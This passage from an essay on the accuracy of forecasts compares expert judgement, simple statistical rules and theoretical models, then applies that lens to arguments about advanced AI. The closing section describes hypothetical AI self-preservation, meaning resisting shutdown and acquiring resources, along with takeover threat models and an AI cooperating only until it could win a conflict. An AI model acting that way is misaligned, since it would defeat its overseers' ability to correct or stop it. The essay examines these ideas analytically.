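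Bueno de Mesquita's supporters often say that the CIA found his model about 90% accurate. The figure comes from Stanley Feder, a CIA analyst who used a version of the model in the 1980s. But Feder reported that traditional methods were also right about 90% of the time, which makes the figure much less impressive. The model did give more specific answers, and by his count it hit the exact outcome twice as often, which would be a valuable advantage.

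Outsiders cannot check most of Bueno de Mesquita's record because he made many of his forecasts for government agencies and private clients. Without a full list, nobody can tell how he chose the published cases, how hard the questions were, or what counted as a correct answer. Some public forecasts are impressive. In 1984 he published an article forecasting that Ali Khamenei and Akbar Hashemi Rafsanjani would come to lead Iran after Ayatollah Khomeini. Iran's clerics chose someone else as successor in 1985, but Khomeini dismissed him in 1989. After Khomeini died that June, Khamenei became supreme leader and Rafsanjani became president.

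A fairer test uses disputes that the model's author did not select. Robert Thomson and other researchers interviewed experts about 162 disputed issues in European Union legislation and compared several models' forecasts with the final laws. A weighted average of the starting positions, which in the fuel example gives 49 instead of 60, predicted the outcomes better than the model in which players challenge each other. That model may do better in harsher politics, because EU governments try hard to reach consensus. But in this test, most of the accuracy came from knowing what each government wanted and how much it cared, and modeling how governments would pressure each other did not improve the forecasts.

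## Tetlock's test of expert forecasters

As with Bueno de Mesquita's record, nobody has a full list of theory-driven forecasts. Historians write about Ehrlich's famine forecast because it failed so badly and Friedman's account of inflation because it did so well, but almost everyone forgets the forecasts that were slightly off. Suppose theorists make 1,000 forecasts, of which 600 come true, and historians later discuss one in ten of the failures but only one in fifty of the successes. Readers will hear about 40 failures and 12 successes and conclude that theory fails 77% of the time, when the true figure is 40%. If historians preferred successes, readers would underestimate the failure rate instead. Adding more famous cases does not help, because historians select those in the same way.

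Estimating a failure rate requires asking many forecasters questions in advance and recording every answer. Philip Tetlock began doing this in the mid-1980s. According to A Medley of Potpourri's *The Peculiar Blindness of Experts* (2019), he had listened to renowned experts discuss Soviet intentions and noticed that their confident predictions often contradicted each other and that counterarguments did not change their minds.

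### How the study worked

*Expert Political Judgment* (Tetlock 2017, first published in 2005) reports the results of Tetlock's test of expert forecasters. He recruited 284 people whose work included commenting or advising on political and economic trends, and collected their forecasts until 2003. They typically had a doctorate and averaged more than twelve years of experience, and some had access to classified information. He asked them about subjects inside and outside their own fields so he could compare specialists with well-informed outsiders.

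Most questions offered three outcomes that covered every possibility. Collins, in *Tetlock’s Expert Political Judgment*, gives the example of whether GDP growth would be below 1.75%, between 1.75% and 3.25%, or above 3.25%. The expert rated each outcome from 0 to 10, with the ratings adding up to 10, and Tetlock treated the ratings as probabilities. He scored the experts on calibration and discrimination.

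Accounts of the study's size differ. Tschoegl and Armstrong (2007), in *Review of Philip E. Tetlock, Expert political judgment*, count 82,361 forecasts, while Cato Unbound's *About this Issue* and the Long Now Foundation (2007) give about 28,000. Both figures are probably right. An expert who answers a three-outcome question states three probabilities, and 82,361 divided by three is about 27,450. The larger figure therefore seems to be the number of probabilities, and the smaller one the number of answers.

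### Experts against guesses and simple rules

Tetlock's best-known comparison was between experts and a dart-throwing chimpanzee, meaning a forecaster who gives each of the three possible outcomes a one-in-three chance. This benchmark is harder to beat than it sounds because exactly one of the three outcomes happens on every question, so the chimp is perfectly calibrated without knowing anything. It has no discrimination, however, because it rates every outcome as equally likely.

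The experts had some ability to tell likely events from unlikely ones, but they lost most of that advantage through overconfidence. Tetlock told Knowledge at Wharton that when experts were 90% confident, the event happened about 70% of the time. Such forecasts have a Brier score of 0.25 (0.7 × 0.01 + 0.3 × 0.81), the same as saying 50% every time. On average, the experts barely beat chance. They also overestimated the probability of change.

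Specialists forecast about as well as intelligent outsiders. Menand, in *Everybody's an Expert*, quotes Tetlock's view that contributors to top journals are no better at reading new situations than journalists or "attentive readers of the New York Times". A little knowledge did help, since a group of Berkeley undergraduates did far worse than both groups. J. Scott Armstrong had reached a similar conclusion in 1980 from about a dozen small studies, in which accuracy stopped improving beyond a low level of expertise.

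Rules that predicted more of the same did better than the experts, and formal statistical models did even better. According to Overcoming Bias' *Foxes vs Hedgehogs*, the best human forecasters explained at most about 20% of the variation in outcomes, while the best models explained 47% on average.

### Hedgehogs and foxes

Tetlock then asked what distinguished the better experts from the worse ones, and found that how they reasoned mattered most. Education, years of experience and access to classified information made no measurable difference. Famous experts did slightly worse than obscure ones. Left-wing and right-wing experts did about equally well, as did realists and idealists, though moderates of every kind tended to beat extremists.

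Tetlock measured this with a questionnaire of thirteen statements. Some came from a standard psychological test of how uncomfortable people are with ambiguity, and others were about politics, such as whether politics is more like a cloud or a clock. One described the philosopher Isaiah Berlin's division of thinkers into hedgehogs, who know one big thing, and foxes, who know many things, and respondents said where they belonged. Tetlock found that one main dimension accounted for much of the pattern in which answers tended to go together, and he named its two ends hedgehog and fox.

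Hedgehogs were the closest thing in Tetlock's study to theory-driven forecasters. Tetlock told the science writer Lehrer that some experts treated politics "as a deductive art" and started from a big premise about human nature or society. Foxes combined many partial ideas and distrusted analogies with the past.

The table uses the figures in Overcoming Bias. Higher scores are better, and the average expert scores zero.

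| Forecaster or rule | Score |
|---|---|
| Statistical models fitted to past data | 0.070 |
| Each case's recent trend continues, stated cautiously | 0.035 |
| Each case's recent trend continues, stated boldly | 0.025 |
| Foxes | 0.015 |
| Average expert | 0 |
| Equal chances for each outcome | −0.010 |
| Hedgehogs | −0.025 |
| Outcomes as frequent as in the recent past (two versions) | −0.025 and −0.045 |

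The gap between foxes and hedgehogs was four times the gap between the average expert and random guessing. Foxes did better on both calibration and discrimination, and the forecasts of the most fox-like experts explained 20% of the variation in outcomes, compared with less than 7% for the most hedgehog-like. But even the foxes were less accurate than a simple rule that recent trends continue. Forecasters who relied instead on the average frequencies of the recent past would have done no better than hedgehogs.

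### Why knowledge hurt hedgehogs

Foxes forecast better inside their own fields than outside them, while hedgehogs forecast worse inside theirs and did especially badly on long-range questions.

Tetlock argues that hedgehogs, specialists with one big idea, use extra knowledge to support that idea. A hedgehog who believes that ethnic division destroys states may hesitate to predict Canada's break-up if they know little about the country, but after studying it for twenty years they can cite many grievances in Quebec and feel certain. Long-range forecasts make this worse, because the expert can imagine the favoured process running its course and overlook what might stop it. Hedgehogs overpredicted change more than foxes did.

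Hedgehogs also learned less from their mistakes. Suppose an expert is 80% sure of a theory that gives a government a 90% chance of falling within five years, while a rival theory gives it a 30% chance. If the government survives, the expert's confidence should fall to 36% under Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for revising probabilities given new evidence. Tetlock found that after a wrong forecast, foxes lowered their confidence by 59% of the prescribed amount and hedgehogs by 19%. In this example, a fox would end at about 54% and a hedgehog at 72%. But after a correct forecast, hedgehogs raised their confidence by 80% of the prescribed amount and foxes by 60%. Hedgehogs could therefore grow more confident in a theory whose forecasts were right no more often than chance.

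### The excuses

Many experts did not accept that they had been wrong. LeCompte, in *Expert Political Judgment*, his chapter-by-chapter review of the book, lists seven defences, all of which resemble arguments that defenders of the famous forecasts have used:

| Defence | A similar argument |
|---|---|
| The conditions for the forecast did not hold | Hansen credited government spending with preventing stagnation |
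| An outside shock intervened | Noren pointed to falling oil prices and Chernobyl |
| It almost happened, or almost didn't | MacEachin said the Politburo might have picked Grishin |
| It will happen later | Ehrlich's defenders say larger harvests have only delayed the famines |
| Politics is too unpredictable to forecast | Waltz said that structures do not determine what states do |
| It was the right mistake to make | Ehrlich's defenders say that his alarm did good |
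| It was bad luck | Ehrlich would have won his bet in most other decades |

Some of these defences are fair. One case rarely shows whether a defence is sound or merely convenient, but with thousands of forecasts Tetlock could check whether experts applied it evenly and whether accepting it changed the ranking. Experts did not apply it evenly; many said that their own forecast had nearly come true, but almost none said the same of rivals' failed forecasts.

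Tetlock then rescored the forecasts in ways that favoured the hedgehogs:

- Some questions were harder than others. Allowing for difficulty helped foxes and hedgehogs alike, so the gap remained.
- An expert may prefer a false alarm to a missed disaster. Tetlock reduced the penalty for the error each expert considered less serious, but no reasonable reduction closed the gap.
- Hedgehogs more often said 0% or 100%, and might deserve extra credit when such bold forecasts came true. The credit did not make up for their bold failures.
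- Experts sometimes disputed what had happened. Foxes did so about as often as hedgehogs, so accepting their objections changed little.
- Partial credit for near misses did help hedgehogs, because they had more misses. Only implausibly generous credit brought them level.

Other hedgehogs said the questions covered too short a period and their theories would prove right in the long run. Tetlock answered that the hedgehogs included free-marketeers, socialists, optimists and doomsayers, so at most a few of them could be right. This is a good reply to hedgehogs as a group, but one of them could still have had the right theory.

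### Rare breaks and false alarms

Tschoegl and Armstrong note that hedgehogs "occasionally got things very right". Some gave high probabilities to upheavals that foxes thought unlikely, but they also predicted many upheavals that never came.

Suppose that 5 of 100 countries break up over a decade. A hedgehog picks out 20 ethnically divided countries, gives each an 80% chance of breaking up, and gives the rest no chance. Four of the five break-ups are on his list, and people will remember him for them. His Brier score is 0.114. A fox who sees no way to tell the countries apart gives each a 5% chance and gets a much better score, 0.048, without singling out any country. If the hedgehog had given 20% to the countries on his list and 1% to the others, he would have scored 0.042, better than the fox, so his theory contained useful information but he was far too sure of it.

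Users of forecasts can correct for this by averaging. Tetlock found that the average of the hedgehogs' forecasts was about as accurate as the average of the foxes' and beat 95% of individual hedgehogs, because the hedgehogs' errors went in different directions and largely cancelled out. Tschoegl, who forecast the Japanese economy for a Swiss bank for six years, says that as a rule of thumb his clients consulted four foxes, one optimistic hedgehog and one pessimistic one, then used the average as the forecast and the spread as a measure of risk. This works only if the hedgehogs disagree. If a field has one dominant theory, as economics did when its textbooks overestimated Soviet growth, averaging its experts' forecasts does not remove their shared error.

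### Criticisms of the study

Bryan Caplan, writing on Econlib (2007), objects that Tetlock's questions were "too hard for experts, and too easy for chimps" because he deliberately left out questions with obvious answers. Tetlock did not ask, for example, whether an economy would grow by 2% or by 1,000,000%. Experts would get such questions right and a chimp guessing at random usually would not, so including enough of them would have made the experts look far better.

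Caplan's objection is a good answer to the claim that experts know no more than chimps, which Tetlock himself has rejected. But it does not show that experts forecast better than extrapolation, because a rule that expects next year to resemble this year would also answer the obvious questions correctly. Leaving those questions out also suited Tetlock's purpose, since nobody pays for advice on them. In an earlier Econlib post (2005), Caplan argued more modestly that experts would gain credibility if they stopped overreaching. He also worried that demagogues would misuse the findings. Tetlock has since said that Michael Gove, a British politician who campaigned to leave the European Union, cited them when dismissing experts.

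A more important limitation is that Tetlock scored people, not theories. If a hedgehog's forecast fails, his theory may be false, or he may have applied a sound theory too confidently. If a fox uses Friedman's theory of inflation as one of several tools, any credit goes to the fox rather than the theory. The hedgehog–fox scale also measures how people describe their own thinking. Collins adds that the experts were filling in a survey, often with little time and nothing at stake, so few would have built a careful model for each question.

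Open-mindedness also has drawbacks. The reviewer in Bayesian Investor's *Book review* (2006) asks whether accuracy keeps rising all the way to the fox end of the scale, and Tetlock's experiments give some reason to doubt this. He asked experts whether Canada would break up, then split the question into detailed scenarios involving elections, a referendum and a recession. Each expert's probabilities should still have added up to 100%, but the totals averaged 158% overall and 209% among foxes. When the foxes had to bring their totals back to 100%, their forecasts were worse than before and no better than the hedgehogs'. Hedgehogs mostly dismissed scenarios that did not fit their views, which protected them from this mistake.

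### The Good Judgment Project

From 2011 to 2015, IARPA, a US intelligence research agency, ran a much larger test. AI Impacts' *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project* describes how five teams and a control group gave probabilities for hundreds of events, mostly between a month and a year ahead. Tetlock and the psychologist Barbara Mellers ran the winning team, the Good Judgment Project. They recruited thousands of volunteers and each year labeled the top 2% "superforecasters". The superforecasters mostly stayed accurate the following year, which is hard to explain by luck.

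Mellers, Tetlock and their colleagues reported in 2015 that volunteers' open-mindedness was only weakly correlated with their accuracy, at about 0.1. Intelligence and political knowledge were better predictors, at about 0.2, and how often people updated their forecasts was better still, at nearly 0.5. Whether volunteers said they were more like a hedgehog or a fox did little to predict their accuracy. A short training course, which included looking for comparable past cases, improved accuracy by roughly a tenth.

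These results weaken the claim that good judgement comes mainly from thinking style, but they don't contradict the earlier finding about hedgehogs. Hedgehogs had done worst on long-range questions in their own fields, whereas the project's questions closed within a year or so, which left little time for events to depart from a grand theory's predictions. Volunteers who enjoy revising probabilities are also unlikely to include many committed theorists.

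IARPA's next tournament, launched in 2017, had similar results. *Forecasting forecaster accuracy* reports that intelligence consistently predicted who would do well, and that psychological tests were useful mainly at the start. Once forecasters had built up a record, it predicted their performance better than the tests did.

In a newer test, published in 2023, Grossmann, Pauer and colleagues asked teams of professional social scientists to forecast trends such as political polarisation and life satisfaction over the following year. The average team did no better than simple statistical rules or the combined forecasts of members of the public. Teams that had studied the particular trend did better, and so did those that used simpler models.

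### Forecasts scored after 25 years

The best evidence on long horizons comes from questions that Tetlock asked in 1988 and 1997 and scored in 2022. *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics* (Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, 2023) compares how well specialists and other forecasters predicted which countries would openly become nuclear powers and which borders would change over the next 5, 10 and 25 years. The table shows average Brier scores, where lower is better.

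| | Specialists | Others | Stating the overall frequency every time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons | 0.034 | 0.057 | 0.08 |
| Borders | 0.097 | 0.092 | 0.13 |

Specialists on nuclear weapons clearly beat the other forecasters. When they gave a country more than a 50% chance of going nuclear, they were wrong 23% of the time, compared with 45% for the others. They spent about a minute on each country. Specialists on borders and secession had no advantage. Forecasters predicted too few border changes, especially over the first five years, so the usual tendency to overpredict change does not hold for every subject.

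A likely reason for the difference is that building a bomb takes years and leaves signs that specialists can interpret, such as reactors and enrichment plants. Borders usually move after a war or the collapse of a government, which is harder to predict. Tetlock and colleagues warn against drawing strong conclusions from the results because the samples were tiny. Only 4 of the 13 forecasters in 1988 and 11 of the 34 in 1997 were nuclear specialists. The researchers had also chosen slow-moving subjects to give forecasters a fair chance.

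The 1997 survey came closer to testing theories, because Tetlock asked forecasters whether they thought nuclear deterrence was fragile or robust. Those who thought it robust gave lower probabilities of nuclear war and scored better by 2022. But their better scores depend on there having been no nuclear war. If one had broken out before 2007, the specialists, who were less worried than the other forecasters, would have scored worse, at 0.85 against 0.73 for the others.

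Tetlock and colleagues propose that rival schools of thought agree in advance on questions they would answer differently, and on how much each would revise its views if its forecasts did worse. This would test the theories themselves, provided the schools kept to the agreement. Some of the 1997 forecasts will take much longer to score. Specialists put the chance of nuclear war by 2097 at 40%, and other forecasters put it at 42%.

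## Simple statistical rules against experts and theoretical models

The rules that beat Tetlock's experts did little more than extend recent trends. Researchers had been comparing experts with simple rules since the 1920s, at first on predictions about individual people, such as whether a prisoner would break parole. Economists later compared simple rules with theoretical models, which tests theories more directly than scoring experts does.

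### Clinical and statistical prediction

In 1928 the American sociologist Ernest Burgess compared a formula with two prison psychiatrists in Illinois at predicting which prisoners would keep their parole. The formula counted how many of 21 facts about a prisoner were favourable, such as his age, his offence and whether he had ever held a job. *The Actuary's Final Word on Algorithmic Decision Making* (Recht, 2025) gives the results for 1,000 men. When the psychiatrists predicted that a man would keep his parole, they were right 85% and 80% of the time, compared with 86% for the formula. When they predicted that he would break it, they were right 30% and 51% of the time, compared with 51% for the formula. The psychiatrists could also answer "uncertain", while the formula made a prediction for every man.

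In *Clinical versus Statistical Prediction* (1954), the psychologist Paul Meehl reviewed studies that compared expert judgment (clinical prediction) with rules based on how often things had happened in the past (statistical prediction). He included only cases where both used the same information and there were few possible outcomes. He concluded that the rules were seldom worse than the experts and often better.

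Later reviews found similar results. William Grove and colleagues analysed 136 comparisons in 2000 and found that formulas were about 10% more accurate than clinicians on average. According to Recht, the formula was clearly better in 46% of them, the two were about equal in 48%, and the clinicians were clearly better in fewer than 6%. In a 2006 review of 48 predictions, the formula did better in 52% and the clinicians in 10%. Recent studies of medical prognosis have found smaller gaps, and often none. The evidence that formulas are rarely worse is therefore stronger than the evidence that they are much better.

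Clinicians object that a formula misses exceptional cases. Meehl's example was a professor who goes to the cinema on 90% of Fridays but has just broken his leg. Anyone who knows about the leg should ignore the formula. Meehl replied that experts should keep count of how often they are right when they overrule it. Suppose the formula predicts that the professor will go every Friday and is right 90 times in 100. An expert overrules it on 20 of those 100 Fridays and is right on 6 of them. She gains 6 correct predictions and loses 14, so she is right 82 times. Overruling the formula helps only if she is right more than half the time when she does it. An economist who says that an old relationship no longer applies is also claiming to have spotted an exception, but few economists have kept such a count.

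Recht argues that Meehl's contest favours the formula almost by definition. If judges score forecasters by their average performance over many cases, the best forecast for people with the same recorded facts is the rate at which the event happens among them, and counting is a good way to estimate a rate. Recht is right about the ideal formula, but a real formula may be far from ideal, and his argument does not explain why one as crude as Burgess's, which gives one point for each factor, does so well.

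### Why equal weights can beat fitted ones

The psychologist Robyn Dawes took up this puzzle in 1979 in *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making*. He reported that giving every fact equal weight often predicts new cases better than using regression to estimate from past cases how much each fact matters, although regression is the obvious way to try to improve on Burgess's method. The table shows the correlation between predictions and outcomes in three of his examples, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one.

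| What the study predicted | Human judges | Equal weights | Fitted weights, new cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neurosis or psychosis (861 patients, 11 test scores) | 0.28 | 0.34 | 0.46 |
| First-year grades (90 students, 10 facts) | 0.33 | 0.60 | 0.57 |
| Later ratings by professors (111 students, 3 facts) | 0.19 | 0.48 | 0.38 |

The 0.19 is uncertain because it comes from only 23 students. But Dawes and a colleague also tried 10,000 sets of random weights in each of five studies, fixing only whether each fact counted for or against. On average, the random weights beat the judges in four studies and tied in the fifth.

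A small example shows how fitting weights to data can make predictions worse. Suppose a college predicts grades from a test score and school marks, which are uncorrelated. All three are in standard units, so grades have a variance of 1. The true weights are 0.4 for the test and 0.2 for the marks, so together they explain 0.4² + 0.2² = 0.20 of the variance in grades. The other 0.80 is chance.

A rule that gives both a weight of 0.3 is off by 0.1 on each, which adds 0.02 (0.1² + 0.1²) to the average squared error. A college that estimates both weights from past students avoids this error but introduces sampling error. Each estimated weight adds about 0.80/n to the average squared error, where n is the number of past students. The fitted rule has two weights to estimate, while the equal rule has only the common 0.3.

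| Past students | Added error, two fitted weights | Added error, one common weight |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.080 | 0.060 |
| 40 | 0.040 | 0.040 |
| 200 | 0.008 | 0.024 |

The 0.02 is what statisticians call bias, the error from a rule being too simple. The rest is variance, the error from fitting the accidents of a particular sample. A more complicated rule usually has less bias and more variance, so it predicts better only with enough data. In the example, the two rules do equally well at 20 students per fact, close to Dawes's advice that fitted weights need 15 to 20 cases per fact before they do better. The psychiatric study had 78 patients per score, and there the fitted weights did much better.

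Equal weights still require somebody to know which facts matter and whether each one raises or lowers the prediction. Dawes thought people were good at this but bad at combining the facts. In one study, doctors examined tissue from 193 patients with Hodgkin's disease, recorded what they saw, and rated how severe each case was. Their overall ratings did not predict how long the patients lived, but a formula that used their recorded observations did. This suggests that theory is useful for choosing the variables, and that a rule should combine them.

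### Exchange rates

By the early 1980s economists had several respected theories of exchange rates. *Empirical Exchange Rate Models of the Seventies* (Meese and Rogoff, 1983) tested three of them. In each, a currency loses value when its country's money supply grows faster than other countries'. The theories differ over whether prices adjust at once and whether the trade balance matters. All three had fitted past data reasonably well.

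Meese and Rogoff estimated each model on monthly data from March 1973, when the major currencies began to float, to November 1976. They forecast the dollar's value up to twelve months ahead, added another month of data, and repeated this until June 1981. Their benchmark was the random walk, which forecasts no change in the exchange rate. They also made the models' forecasts conditional on the actual future values of money supplies, incomes and interest rates, which no real forecaster would have had.

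The random walk still had the smallest errors almost every time. The table gives the typical error, in per cent, of forecasts made twelve months ahead, for a version that uses price levels instead of money supplies and incomes.

| Dollar against | No change | Flexible prices | Sticky prices | Sticky prices and trade balance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| German mark | 12.98 | 15.25 | 16.89 | 17.52 |
| Japanese yen | 18.31 | 21.80 | 20.55 | 20.65 |
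| British pound | 9.96 | 12.51 | 12.28 | 14.77 |
| Average of major currencies | 8.65 | 10.48 | 9.52 | 9.45 |

The no-change forecast was itself poor, though better than the others. Sampling error is probably not the main reason the theoretical models lost to it. Meese and Rogoff also fixed the models' coefficients at values taken from theory and earlier research, which removes most of that error, and the no-change forecast was still more accurate at horizons under a year. They suspected that the models left something out, or that relationships had shifted after the oil shocks. Their follow-up, *Was It Real?* (1985), reports that the models did "somewhat less badly" in the Reagan years.

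Engel, Mark and West (2008), in *Exchange Rate Models Are Not as Bad as You Think*, gave the theories a better defence. In these models a currency is an asset, so its value today depends mostly on what people expect it to be worth later:

exchange rate now = (1 − b) × current conditions + b × exchange rate expected next month

Suppose that half of any month's change in conditions carries over into the next month. If b is 0.5, a 1% change in conditions last month implies that the exchange rate will move by 0.33% this month. If b is 0.98, the implied move is only 0.02%, because traders have already allowed for the rest. Typical monthly forecast errors in the 1970s were 2% to 4%, so nobody could have detected such a small effect. Engel and colleagues think b is close to 1, in which case the theory implies that a no-change forecast will be almost impossible to beat.

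This defence protects the theory, as the similar argument about efficient markets does, but it doesn't help a company that needs a forecast. Engel and colleagues also pooled data from many countries and found that the models beat the no-change rule in forecasts four years ahead, though they warned that the advantage might not last.

The models have since improved. *Exchange Rate Models are Better than You Think* (Engel and Wu, 2024) estimated a standard model over successive twenty-year periods and found that its fit rose almost steadily. Since 1999 the model has accounted for 25% to 30% of the monthly changes in the dollar against the euro, the pound and three other currencies, and about 40% against the Canadian and Australian dollars. Engel and Wu credit central banks for now raising interest rates firmly when inflation rises. Before that, a currency could move simply because traders expected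 it to.

Their explanation is plausible, and it implies that a regime change can make a theory either more or less accurate. But the model explains exchange rates using events from the same month, so a forecaster would first have to predict those events. It also includes measures of global financial stress that economists added after noticing how the dollar behaves in crises. The paper treats the yen and the Swiss franc separately because the standard model handles them badly.

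### Inflation

In 2001 Andrew Atkeson and Lee Ohanian ran a similar test of the Phillips curve, comparing its forecasts with a simple rule that inflation over the next year would equal inflation over the past year. For the United States from 1984 to 1999, none of the versions of the curve they tried was more accurate than this rule, and neither were the forecasts of the Federal Reserve's staff.

James Stock and Mark Watson later found that the result depends on the period. Phillips-curve forecasts did better than simple rules in the 1970s and early 1980s, when both inflation and unemployment varied widely. Stock and Watson concluded that the curve helps mainly when unemployment is far from its normal level. This did not hold after 2008, when unemployment was high but inflation fell less than the curve predicted, an episode known as the missing disinflation.

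A central bank that believes in the Phillips curve can also remove the evidence for it from the data. If low unemployment threatens to raise inflation by a point, and the bank raises interest rates just enough to prevent this, inflation does not change and unemployment seems to have no effect on it. Michael McLeay and Silvana Tenreyro made this argument in 2019. Similarly, a house with a thermostat uses more fuel on cold days while the indoor temperature hardly changes, so someone who saw only fuel use and indoor temperature might conclude that fuel does not heat houses. Atkeson and Ohanian's result therefore shows that the Phillips curve was a poor forecasting tool under a competent central bank, but it leaves open whether the theory behind the curve is true.

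### The Fragile Families Challenge

Matthew Salganik and his colleagues organised a prediction contest with a large amount of data, which should have helped complicated models. They used a study that had followed 4,242 American families since the birth of a child around 2000. Researchers had recorded almost 13,000 variables about each family by the time the child was nine. Teams had to predict six outcomes at age fifteen: the child's school grades, the child's perseverance, and whether the family had suffered material hardship, been evicted, had a parent laid off or had a parent in job training. They saw the outcomes for half the families and predicted the rest.

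The organisers published the results of 160 teams in 2020. Their benchmark was a simple regression on the mother's education, marital status and race, and on the same or a similar outcome at age nine. The best entries explained about 20% of the variation in hardship and grades and about 5% in each of the other outcomes, which was only slightly better than the benchmark. Different methods tended to make the same mistakes about the same families.

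Dawes's rule of thumb explains part of this. Fitted weights need 15 to 20 cases per variable, but each team had answers for about 2,100 families, or one family for every six variables. Machine-learning methods can ignore most variables, but they cannot learn much about rare combinations of circumstances from so few families. Ian Lundberg, Salganik and others interviewed 40 of the families and reported in 2024 that some events were also unpredictable because they happened after the last survey or because the survey had not asked about their causes.

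More data can help with the first problem. In 2023 a team led by Germans Savcisens trained a model on Danish government registers covering about six million people. It predicted which adults would die within four years better than simpler methods did. But death has well-recorded causes, so this result gives little reason to expect better forecasts of school grades or evictions.

### Forecasting a year of social change

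The Forecasting Collaborative, a tournament that Grossmann and colleagues reported in 2023, asked social scientists to predict trends in whole societies instead of outcomes for individuals. In spring 2020, 86 teams received about three years of monthly data and forecast the next twelve months for up to twelve American trends, including life satisfaction, support for the two parties, and racial and gender bias. The organisers compared these forecasts with the historical average, the most recent value, a straight-line trend and the average forecast of 802 members of the public. Six months later, 120 teams entered a second round with newer data.

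The average team beat none of these benchmarks. Better forecasts came from teams that used simple models, had experience of the trend, included people from several disciplines, or started from past data. These are correlations across teams that chose their own methods, so they do not prove that a team would improve by adopting these practices.

The forecasts covered the first year of the Covid pandemic, which makes the result more interesting. If social theory helps most when the past is no longer a reliable guide, this was a good opportunity for it to outperform extrapolation. On average it did not, perhaps because few theories of prejudice or life satisfaction predict how a pandemic would affect either.

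Researchers have since tested language models as forecasters too. In a 2024 paper, Luke Hewitt and colleagues asked GPT-4 to predict the results of 70 survey experiments in the United States. Its predictions correlated at 0.85 with the measured effects, and about as strongly for experiments whose results were not public when the model was trained. This is impressive, although predicting how people will answer a survey next week is easier than predicting how a society will change.

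ForecastBench, run by the Forecasting Research Institute, continually compares language models with human forecasters on real events. Most of its questions close within a year. In October 2025 the best language model had a Brier score of 0.101, compared with 0.081 for superforecasters (lower is better). The institute projected from the trend that the models would catch up around the end of 2026. A language model is a very large fitted rule, so its success on these questions supports Meehl's case for statistical prediction more than it supports theory.

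### When theory adds accuracy

Every rule fitted to past cases assumes that future cases will resemble them. The Lucas critique is that this assumption can fail for rules fitted under an old policy. Recht notes that some medical risk scores stay in use for decades although they become inaccurate within years, while technology companies constantly retrain their prediction systems. A no-change rule needs no retraining, but it misses every turning point.

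Theory can do better if it identifies something that stays the same when circumstances change. The economist Daniel McFadden provided an example in the 1970s, before the opening of BART, the San Francisco area's new rail system. BART had no past ridership, so extending the past would have given a forecast of zero. McFadden assumed that people choose how to travel by weighing cost, travel time and waiting. He estimated how much each mattered from commuters' existing choices between cars and buses, then described the new trains in the same terms. His model forecast that 6.3% of commuters would use BART, and 6.2% did. The official forecast was 15%. McFadden later said that he had been lucky to come so close, given the model's margin of error.

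The forecasters of 1945 also applied a past relation to new circumstances, but theirs described how households spent money during the Depression, and four years of saving changed their spending habits. McFadden's relation described how the same people valued their time, and a new train gave them no reason to value it differently. Neither relation was certain to hold in the new circumstances, but McFadden had some evidence that his would, because it already covered two quite different ways of travelling.

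Isaiah Andrews, Drew Fudenberg and colleagues tested this idea more systematically in a paper first circulated in 2022, using experiments in which people stated what a gamble was worth to them. Machine-learning methods predicted the answers better than economic theories when the researchers trained and tested them on the same group of people and gambles, but the theories did better on new groups and new gambles. The theories had only a few adjustable parameters, which limited how closely they could fit the first set of data, including patterns that did not apply to the second.

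## Are arguments about advanced AI closer to social theory or to physics?

Nobody has built an AI that far exceeds people at almost every task, so arguments about how such a system would behave have to come mostly from theory. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer and researcher, is the best-known person making them. In *The Weak Inside View* (2008) he put his forecasts on the level of "qualitative physics", meaning they could give the direction of a change but not its size. Some of his critics think such arguments are closer to Marxism than to physics.

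### The arguments, premise by premise

Instrumental convergence is the claim that agents with very different goals would seek similar means, such as resources and continued operation. The computer scientist Steve Omohundro set it out in 2008 in *The Basic AI Drives*. A robot whose only goal is to win at chess cannot win if someone switches it off, and it will win more often with more computing power. It therefore has a reason to resist being switched off and to acquire more computers, although nobody gave it either aim. Omohundro said these drives would appear unless something counteracted them, which makes his claim a tendency law in Mill's sense. *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions* (Armstrong, Sotala and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2014) nevertheless assesses it as a prediction, alongside four others.

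The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave instrumental convergence its present name in 2012. He paired it with the claim that almost any level of intelligence could in principle go with almost any goal. A system could know everything about human happiness without caring about it. If this is right, intelligence alone would not guarantee that an AI is kind. But Bostrom's claim is only about what is possible, not about how likely developers are to build an AI with harmful goals.

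In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Yudkowsky and his colleague Nate Soares combined these ideas with claims about how developers train AI. Their case needs four premises:

- Training does not reliably give an AI the goals its developers want, and nobody can predict which goals it will have.
- Almost none of those possible goals would lead a very powerful AI to leave people alive.
- A superintelligent AI, one far more capable than people, would win a conflict with them.
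- Developers cannot learn from the decisive failure, because nobody would survive it.

The title is a conditional forecast with no date. Armstrong and Sotala classify AI predictions of this form as scenarios. If the four premises are independent, someone who is 95% sure of the conclusion has to be almost 99% sure of each. But being wrong about one premise would not necessarily make people safe, because an AI with ordinary selfish human motives could also be dangerous if it were powerful enough.

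The founders of the AI company Mechanize dispute the premise about training. Yudkowsky and Soares compare training with evolution, which selected people for having children but produced people who like ice cream. Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, reply that evolution could act only on genes, which hold far less information than a brain, while training adjusts every connection in an artificial network. They think a child's upbringing is a closer comparison, since someone raised where everyone condemns lending at interest will predictably condemn it too. This is a good objection to the evolutionary analogy, but upbringing is not that reliable either, since in many countries each generation has been less religious than its parents.

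Yudkowsky and Soares argue that developers get only one try, because they can test their methods only before an AI is able to defeat humanity. Barnett and colleagues also dispute this premise, on the grounds that power comes in degrees. Microsoft, for example, is too strong for anyone to switch off easily but too weak to take over the world. They think AI systems will probably pass through a similar stage, in which people can notice problems and fix them.

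The before-and-after argument resembles the Lucas critique. An AI that would lose a conflict has a reason to cooperate whatever its goals, so its good behaviour may not continue once it could win. Economists had some warning in the case of inflation, because their estimates shifted from year to year. If AI systems become more powerful gradually, developers might get a similar warning, unless the systems can hide what they would do.

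### The comparison with Marxism

Christian Perone, a machine learning blogger, argues that futurists repeat the mistake Popper found in Marxism by presenting speculation about history as science. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel made a related comparison after reading *The House of Government*, a history of the Bolsheviks. Russia's revolutionary factions argued fiercely over whether to speak for the working class or the whole people, and whether history followed universal laws, but none anticipated what economists now consider more important for development, such as knowledge scattered among many people and the freedom to start businesses. Patel wonders whether people who debate advanced AI are also asking the wrong questions.

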